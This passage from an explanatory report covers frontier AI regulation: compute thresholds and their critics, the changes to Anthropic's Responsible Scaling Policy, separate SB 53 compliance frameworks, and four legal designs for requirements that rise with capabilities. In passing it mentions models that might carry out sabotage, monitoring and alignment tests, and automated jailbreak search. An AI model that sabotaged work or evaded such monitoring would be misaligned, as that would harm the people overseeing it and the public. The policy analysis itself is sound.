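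Revenue tests can also miss new companies. California counts revenue from the previous calendar year, so a new company could release its first dangerous model before it had any revenue to count.

None of these tests can catch developers that the compute threshold misses, because US lawmakers apply them only to developers that have already passed that threshold. If a bill instead covered any developer that passed either the compute threshold or a spending test, it would include a high-spending lab whose best model was just short of 10²⁶ FLOP. But it would also include companies that spend heavily on AI without building anything near the frontier, and lawmakers would have to exempt them some other way.

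### Hooker's critique and the reply

The best-known case against compute thresholds is an early paper, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), which called them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Sara Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, which develops language models. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, and that researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities would appear at which scale. She also argued that no government had justified its choice of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, or properly specified how to count them.

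Hooker's evidence included small models that beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters, and Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B. She attributed such results to cleaner data, better training methods and extra computation when the model is used. A short version of her argument for policymakers, from Cohere (2024), added that thresholds could draw safety staff away from harms that were already happening. Hooker wanted a threshold that adjusts automatically to the range of models released each year, and an index combining several measures of risk.

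These comparisons between newer and older models show that a given capability becomes cheaper to develop over time, but not that the most dangerous models of any one year will be cheap to develop. They also count parameters instead of training compute, which depends on the amount of training data as well.

Heim and Koessler wanted compute to serve only as a first filter, and defenders of compute thresholds say such a filter has to be easy to apply and roughly right, not exact. Transformer argued that new dangers would probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, because those had consistently been the leading language models. After reasoning models appeared, Erben, Negele and colleagues conceded that the link between compute and capability had weakened, but they still found every other measure worse for use before release.

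Later evidence supports Hooker's argument that capabilities can grow without a matching increase in training compute. GPT-5 and the reasoning models are examples of what she warned about, and open-weight models now trail the leaders in cyber tasks by only about half a year. Defenders of thresholds have more support for their claim that the largest models reach new dangers first, since Anthropic's first ASL-3 model was probably its largest to date. A threshold near the frontier can still give a government early notice of a new ability, but it is a poor way to find developers who reach that ability later.

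A threshold's errors matter less when the law provides a way to correct them. Erben, Negele and colleagues point out that the EU's threshold does not need to be perfect, because the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below it. The laws in California, New York and Illinois include neither this power nor the EU's procedure for rebutting a classification, so the argument that compute works as a rough first filter applies much less well to them.

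The same study suggests that regulators use these errors to catch false reports, by investigating any model that performs unusually well for the compute its developer has reported. This would also pick out an honest developer that had found a way to reach the same abilities with much less compute.

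## How did companies change their safety levels once laws required frameworks?

Nearly eight weeks after California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, Anthropic stopped using AI safety levels to specify the protections its future models would need. It had already written a separate document to meet its legal duties, and OpenAI published one of its own in May. Anthropic had begun loosening its policy well before any law required a framework, so the law may not explain the change, although the timing suggests that companies cut back their promises once a state could enforce them.

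### Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) began by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, has no such commitment. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic no longer implies it will pause if it cannot keep risks acceptable.

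Anthropic still uses "ASL-3" as a name for protections it has in place. It no longer lists controls in advance for more capable models, an approach it now calls "overly rigid". Instead, it describes the argument a developer should be able to make about the remaining risk. It also separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following those recommendations on its own.

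Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps this structure. It took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on December 2.

| What AI systems can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that neither users nor thieves become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
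| Replace the scarce experts needed to design new weapons of these kinds | Apply ASL-3 protections to more uses; advise policymakers | The same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
| Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models' abilities, behavior and monitoring | A strong argument that the models will not do so |
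| Automate or greatly speed up AI research | Security research, full logs of AI development, alignment tests, reports with outside review | Strong arguments covering state-backed users, the company's own staff and the models themselves |

SL4 is a benchmark for stopping state-level attackers from stealing a model's weights. In its older policy, Anthropic called that kind of security ASL-4 and treated it as the company's own future duty.

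Anthropic kept the protections it already had but, as Williams and Freund explain, changed the starting point for future ones. Under the old policy, it started from strict safeguards and could relax them if a rival went ahead without any. It now starts from lighter safeguards and promises to add to them in certain situations. If it is about to have a model that can dramatically speed up research, and has clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay until it can make a strong safety argument or loses its lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong protections and its own are weaker. If a single competitor finds a better safeguard that costs no more, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

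Anthropic also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, along with cyberattacks, which had been on its watch list. Williams and Freund found no explanation and guessed that the company now thought these risks were unlikely to end in catastrophe. That view looked doubtful for cyberattacks by August, when OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra.

Anthropic replaced its old commitments with two kinds of publication. Every three to six months, it issues a Risk Report, which assesses the overall risk from its released models and some internal ones and explains why the company went ahead. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public, nonbinding goals, some of which Anthropic has met. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, its automated search for jailbreaks met one goal in October, almost three months early, by matching the combined efforts of outsiders in its bug bounty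 program.

### The threshold for automated research

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the junior-researcher threshold, the lower of version 2.2's two thresholds for automated AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Reaching the threshold would have required the company to write a safety case.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the junior-researcher threshold and kept a single, higher one. Anthropic had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it was still doing the analysis, but it removed the obligation shortly before it might have applied.

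Anthropic now considers the research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles. The pace has doubled if capabilities improve in one year as much as they normally would in two, and automated research is a plausible cause of much of the gain. In Anthropic's example, computation and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, which makes a ninefold gain overall, so a doubled pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

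On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The company did not think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

An outside review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), had already called it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15, while agreeing that they posed little catastrophic risk. METR had seen a private version of the report, and Zinner says METR calculated that the private figures implied progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of two. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned toward thinking the threshold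 had not been crossed in July.

Meeting the threshold called for the plans in the table above, not a required set of safeguards, and Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company then paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30 so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic had said in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. It is also free to resume, and no published test lets outsiders judge whether it does so too early.

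### Separate documents for the law

In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulations, and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy. The framework sorts models into tiers by capability and covers cyberattacks, radiological weapons and nuclear weapons, all three of which Anthropic removed from the voluntary policy two months later. Anthropic's July 2026 description of the framework adds harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that every signatory of the EU Code must address. The tiers and the longer list of risks therefore remain in the document Anthropic wrote for regulators, and a likely reason is that the EU Code requires both.

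OpenAI followed on May 28, 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework, which serves as both its SB 53 framework and the public summary of the framework required under the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

According to Nolan's *OpenAI Mapped Its Safety Stack to the Law*, Google DeepMind had no separate compliance document by the middle of the year. It had instead added the Tracked Capability Levels to its existing framework in April, soon after Anthropic stopped specifying levels. Nolan leaves Meta and xAI out of the comparison, but considers it an open question whether xAI would publish a framework for California or risk a fine.

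Nolan warns that a company with two documents can put its ambitious language in the voluntary one and the legal minimum in the binding one. A court might not accept that division. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and Anthropic's voluntary policy seems to fit that definition whatever the company calls it. In response, Anthropic could cite a footnote saying that the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and does not adopt any statutory definition. Even if that argument succeeds, SB 53's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk could still apply to statements in the policy.

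### Following a framework and changing it

When Anthropic published its compliance document, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not abandon their commitments "quietly". This is accurate, but the protection is fairly weak. California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a large developer to comply with its own framework but lets the developer rewrite it. After a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. No official has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification.

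Suppose the large company with $4 billion in revenue has a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon. Its framework assigns such models to "level 3", which requires filters on dangerous biology questions. Customers complain about blocked answers, and a rival has no filters, so the company decides to move the model down to level 2, which doesn't require filters.

If the company switches the filters off while its framework still requires level 3, it breaks California law and could owe up to $1 million. If it amends the framework first, it can switch them off legally, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons in time. The fact that a rival does not use such filters would count as a reason. The law is less clear about the weeks before publication, when the company would be following a version that the public could not yet see. The attorney general might argue that leaving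 the old version online was misleading. The company could avoid that dispute by publishing the new version the day it made the change.

The same decision is harder to carry out under the EU Code. A signatory must record how and why it changed its framework and send the new version to the AI Office. It must also reconsider whether the model's risks are acceptable without the filters. If not, it must restrict or withdraw the model, even if a rival has been careless. The company could also loosen its definition of acceptable risk, because the Code does not set one. But it would have to justify the looser definition to a regulator, which could find it inadequate under the AI Act and fine the company up to $120 million.

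Enforcing either rule depends on someone noticing a violation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed the main procedures in its voluntary policy. The EU's AI Office can at least demand information from providers.

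### Law, competition or an approaching threshold?

A company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a good reason to promise less. That would explain why Anthropic and OpenAI keep their legal commitments in separate documents, but it explains Anthropic's February rewrite of its voluntary policy less well. Once Anthropic's legal commitments were in a separate compliance framework, breaking a promise in the voluntary policy was less likely to lead to a fine, so Anthropic had less legal reason to weaken that policy.

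The loosening also started before California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, so the law cannot have caused all of it. In October 2024, Anthropic made its ASL-3 requirements less detailed and broadened the exception for competition from less careful rivals. In March 2025, it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below, arguing that capabilities do not fall neatly into levels. That May, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises, and noted that the United States had no binding rules for frontier AI.

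Anthropic attributes the rewrite to competition, politics and the ambiguity of capability tests. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. It also says that the government help it had hoped for did not come in a political climate hostile to regulation, and that some of the safeguards it had imagined may be impossible for one company. RAND describes SL5, its standard for resisting the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

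Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite are convenient for a company that wants to keep selling its models, but they do fit the details. Anthropic kept the protections it could maintain alone and turned the most demanding ones into recommendations for everyone.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favorably. They prefer an honest policy to a promise that a company would not keep, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They value the Risk Reports for covering internal models and explaining Anthropic's decisions. But they think the rewrite makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also object to Anthropic setting its own goals and judging its own progress. They think Anthropic should push harder for regulation if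 the real problem is that no company can realistically act alone. Anthropic has since asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, though its draft bill would have made that power very hard to use.

The November pause complicates the argument from competition, because Anthropic held back its models even though its rivals had not promised to do the same. In an essay the same day, Amodei still called halting all AI development infeasible and undesirable.

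Competition and politics explain Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy better than fear of fines does, but it may also have mattered that the company's models were nearing the junior-researcher threshold. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that its models had crossed a threshold, and in February the company was finding it hard to rule out that they had.

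## Could a law raise its requirements as capabilities rise?

A company can rewrite its safety levels when its models get close to one, as Anthropic did in February 2026. A legislature could instead pass a law that requires stronger safeguards for more capable models, even if their developers no longer want them. None of the three US state laws does this.

A law whose requirements rise with capabilities must establish who chooses which capabilities matter and who decides whether a model has them. There are four main designs. A law can require outside testing of every model above a compute threshold and base the required safeguards on the results. It can direct an agency to set capability thresholds and keep them current. It can require "adequate" safety and license evaluators to judge whether that standard is met. Or it can set a limit on how much risk the public will bear and have experts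 work out which capabilities would exceed it.

### Compute first, then tests

In June 2026 Dario Amodei proposed a version of the first design. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require testing for models above a compute threshold, much as aircraft must be tested. A government agency could do the testing, or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects could do it. A legislature could go further than Amodei did and name in the statute both the ability to test for and the safeguard required if a model has it.

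This design fails if a dangerous model is never tested because it took too little computation to train. To address this, Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has suggested that the FRONTIER Act let the Commerce Department raise or lower the compute threshold. Under his proposal, a model would also count as a frontier model if it scored high enough on any one of a set of benchmarks that the department chose and updated.

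King's second test could cover the efficient rival whose dangerous model took only 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. But it would also give small developers a reason not to run the benchmarks. Officials could reduce that problem by running the benchmarks themselves on any model already on sale, though this would help only after release.

### Statute or regulation?

If thresholds have to change often, an agency seems the natural choice to set them. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), compares definitions written by legislators with those written by agencies. Agencies usually know the subject better and can revise their rules without a new law. A statute is harder to pass, but it has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to overturn in court. Many laws combine the two approaches. For example, Congress could refer to models that substantially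 help non-experts make biological weapons and leave an agency to specify the test and the threshold score.

Agencies act faster than Congress but are still slow. A federal agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments, respond to them, publish the final rule and then wait another 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. White House review of economically important rules typically adds several months. Anthropic's older policy required a full new round of tests after six months of improvements to a model, so a threshold that took a year to write could be two rounds of tests behind when it took effect.

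Congress can speed up rulemaking by setting a deadline or waiving the comment period, and an agency can skip steps for "good cause". In October 2023, the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule against selling certain advanced chips to China.

Lawsuits also cause delays. In 2010 the Energy Department defined a "small electric motor" as one of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above one horsepower was not small. The department won because courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, which they no longer do. An AI developer could similarly argue that its model does not "substantially help" anyone make a weapon if it helps with only one step.

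Express authority to define the term would avoid most such disputes, but Congress has to choose the scope of that authority carefully. *Legal Considerations* points out that an agency with power only over the compute figure might be unable to respond if some other factor became more important. A very broad grant could conflict with the constitutional rule that Congress may not delegate its power to legislate. The Supreme Court has used that rule to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935, but some commentators expect the Court to strengthen it. The safest text would name the kinds of dangerous capability and leave the measurements to the agency.

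### Principles before rules

Schuett and colleagues question whether lawmakers should write specific requirements yet. A rule such as "filter these biology questions" is easy to enforce, but it can go out of date and encourage companies to do only what it specifies. A principle such as "keep risk at an acceptable level" lasts longer, but companies are less sure how to comply with it.

They suggest asking how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows which behavior would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and whether companies' interests match the public's. For frontier AI in 2024, their answers mostly favored principles, except for reporting, where regulators could already list the information they wanted. They also wanted regulators to build expertise urgently and suggested that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices.

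Their advice depends on stated assumptions, including that many safety practices are still new and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The first assumption has become weaker for biological weapons, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each added safeguards when a model might have crossed a threshold. By the paper's reasoning, a legislature could now consider a specific rule for biological weapons while keeping a general principle for manipulation.

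Regulation can become less specific over time. US nuclear regulators started with detailed requirements but moved toward principles from the 1990s, because the requirements were burdensome and had not prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues add that nuclear regulators, unlike AI regulators, began with more expertise than the industry.

Licensed evaluators could apply a principle that the government lacks the staff to apply itself. The FRONTIER Act would use them for the largest developers, and King praises it for keeping today's technical standards out of the statute. The idea goes back to "regulatory markets," which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed in 2023. Under their proposal, the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them.

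A law that requires adequate safeguards gets stricter as models become more capable, without any amendment, because safeguards that are adequate for a weak model may not be for a strong one. However, nobody can say in advance which safeguards a particular capability will require, and two evaluators could disagree about the same model.

### From acceptable risk to a capability threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind chose their capability thresholds without saying what probability of catastrophe they would consider too high. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a critique of Anthropic's first policy, recommended that companies define verifiable risk thresholds for their safety levels. Koessler and colleagues explain how to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable. Experts then build a risk model, which traces the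 steps from an AI system's capability to harm. Finally, they find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.

Suppose a regulator decides that a new AI model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty biological attack. If experts think ten groups a year would try to use the model for such an attack, the capability threshold is an increase of about 1 in 100,000 in each group's chance of success. If filters stop nine of the ten groups from getting any help, the model can raise the remaining group's chance by 1 in 10,000 without exceeding the limit, so the regulator could accept a model ten times as helpful.

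These figures are invented, and the real ones would be very uncertain. If 100 groups were trying, the threshold without filters would be ten times stricter. Evaluators would also have to convert a test result into the chance that an attack would succeed. Anthropic's bioweapons trial measured how good people's plans were, which doesn't directly show whether an attack would work.

Other industries have limits like these. In Britain, a nuclear plant poses an unacceptable risk if a member of the public has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of dying because of it. Below 1 in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, companies in many industries must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Two such limits would give an AI law three tiers, with stricter duties in each higher tier.

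Choosing the number is largely a political decision. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which acceptable limits for an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. Regulators would also have to decide what baseline to compare a new model with. If the baseline may include the danger that rivals' models already pose, or soon will, each company could justify recklessness by pointing to the others.

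A fixed limit on risk makes it harder for a company to see its estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable, but it also gives the company more reason to produce a low estimate. One remedy is to ask separate experts about each stage of an attack, such as acquiring or releasing a pathogen, so that no one expert determines the total. Still, Koessler and colleagues want such estimates to be used, for now, only to inform capability thresholds.

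### Anthropic's regulatory ladder

In February 2026, as it loosened its own policy, Anthropic promised to publish proposals for a "regulatory ladder" by July 1. The ladder, as described in Anthropic's *Previous goals*, would require transparency and basic oversight for current frontier models. As capabilities grew, developers would face more rigorous outside testing, stronger incident reporting and deeper government oversight. For the most advanced models, regulation might come to resemble that of nuclear energy or finance.

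Anthropic says its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, met this goal. The framework covers the lower and middle parts of the ladder in detail, with published risk reports, outside evaluation and several ways to block a model. But it gives every covered developer mostly the same duties, and it does not specify which capability would move a model up a step or what nuclear-style regulation would require. A few duties would scale. Anthropic wants security to match the consequences of a theft, and would require more frequent risk reports if progress accelerates.

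In his June essay, Amodei gave a reason for leaving the highest tiers undefined. He compared current models to airplanes and said that later ones might be more like nuclear materials, but he thought it was too early to design rules for those. This is a reasonable argument for waiting to specify the safeguards, but a less persuasive one for waiting to set the conditions that would require them, because safety levels were originally meant to set those conditions before a company had a valuable model to protect.

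Even the ideas Anthropic had published went far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In October, Anthropic set itself two further policy goals: to publish a proposal on evaluators who work inside AI companies by December 15, and one on controlling the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027. It may instead explain why it decided against publishing the second.

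### One model under four designs

Suppose a statute sets a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and names one capability: substantially helping people with basic training to make a biological weapon. An agency has set the capability threshold at twice the score of a control group in a planning trial. A model that reaches this capability threshold must have filters on dangerous biology questions and protection against theft by criminal groups. These details and the deadlines below are invented.

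1. A company notifies the agency that it is training a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
2. When training ends, the agency assigns a licensed evaluator at random. The evaluator has 30 days and gets a version of the model without its safety training.
3. People using the model score 2.5 times as high as the control group, but the margin of error runs from 1.7 to 5.3, about as wide as in Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4.
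4. The agency orders the safeguards. The company may release the model as long as they are in place.
5. The company appeals, arguing that the true figure could be below two. The order stays in force during the appeal but lapses after 90 days unless a court upholds it.

The appeal depends on who has the burden of proof. A trial this imprecise may not be enough for the agency to prove that the model has the capability, but the safeguards stay if the company must prove that the model lacks it. A legislature could reasonably put the burden on the company when the order only requires filters and better security, and on the agency when it wants to keep the model off the market, because a mistaken ban costs the company much more.

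The same company could get stuck at a different point under each design.

| Design | Who sets the requirement | Who judges the model | Where the case could stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute filter, then tests | Legislature | Government or independent testers | At the start, if the model took only 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP; later, over an unclear result |
| Agency thresholds | Agency | Agency, using test results | Before testing, if the agency has not finished its rule or a court has blocked it |
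| Adequate safety | Nobody in advance | Licensed evaluator | At the evaluator's opinion, if it accepts weak filters |
| Public risk limit | Regulator, with experts deriving the capability threshold | Agency, using risk estimates and tests | At the estimate, if the company's experts and the agency's differ a hundredfold |

The example combines parts of several designs, which work better together. The agency can use a compute filter to decide which models to examine, and a public risk limit to justify setting the threshold at two rather than five. A general duty of adequate safety would cover dangers that nobody had thought to name.

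### Abuse, weak evaluators and delay

An official who can tighten the requirements on a model could use that power against a company the government dislikes. Anthropic suggests several protections in its framework. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and a developer could get a quick court review. In urgent cases the agency could act before that review, but its order would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it.

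These protections work best when the law or a regulation states which capability requires which safeguard, because a judge can then compare the order with the text. Under a general standard of adequate safety, it is much harder to show that an official acted in bad faith. Courts are also little help against favoritism, since a company that gets lenient treatment will not sue. Publishing the test results would let rivals and outside researchers notice such treatment.

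Weak evaluators are a more serious problem. King expects competition to improve them, since no developer wants an evaluator known to be slow or incompetent. But competition could also reward lenient evaluators. In its framework, Anthropic acknowledges this danger and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October had a weaker protection. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), labs could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that wants to be hired again still has a reason to please its client. Random assignment removes that reason, and an industry fund could pay the fees, but both need enough competent evaluators. Until those exist, government testers may be the better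 choice. King wants Congress to invest heavily in the Commerce Department's testing center, and the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have authorized $100 million a year for it.

Companies worry that tests and appeals will delay their products. Deadlines for the evaluator help, as does a rule that lets a company release a model once the safeguards are in place. Delays in updating the thresholds matter more for safety. An agency can update them in months if Congress has given it clear authority and a deadline, but amending the statute could take years. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation the new Congress passes. If every increase in requirements needed a new law, supporters would have to overcome such opposition each time.
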